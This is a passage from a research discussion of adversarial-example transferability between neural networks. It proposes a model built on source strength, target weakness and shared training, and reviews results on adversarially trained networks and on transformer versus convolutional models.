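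A better model would also include the strength of the source, a, and the weakness of the target, b:

T(A → B) ≈ a(A) + b(B) + f(s(A, B))

Demontis and colleagues measured gradient alignment, which is symmetric like f(s), but their estimate of the damage also depends on the target's sensitivity. In the driving-scene and *Demiguise Attack* experiments, some models were poor sources for every target, so source strength mattered too. In the sound-event experiment, louder perturbations may also have hidden the effect of a shared input format.

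The averages in *Defense That Attacks* show why the model needs all three terms. Ordinary targets lost 45.4 points to attacks from ordinary sources and 51.7 to attacks from adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training made the sources 6.3 points stronger. Adversarially trained targets lost 16.2 points to attacks from ordinary sources. If only source strength and target weakness mattered, they should have lost 16.2 + 6.3 = 22.5 points to attacks from adversarially trained sources, but they lost 51.2. The additional 28.7 points must come from the training that the two networks share, since the architectures are the same in all four averages.

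We can't reliably predict from network type which direction of transfer will be stronger. Mamede and colleagues compared transfer in both directions between transformers and convolutional networks among the 60 deepfake classifiers. Convolutional sources did better by an average of 2.30 points under AutoAttack, and transformer sources by 0.89 points under CW-EOT, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction. The asymmetry in the pedestrian experiment may therefore be specific to Deformable DETR, or to patches, rather than a general property of transformers.
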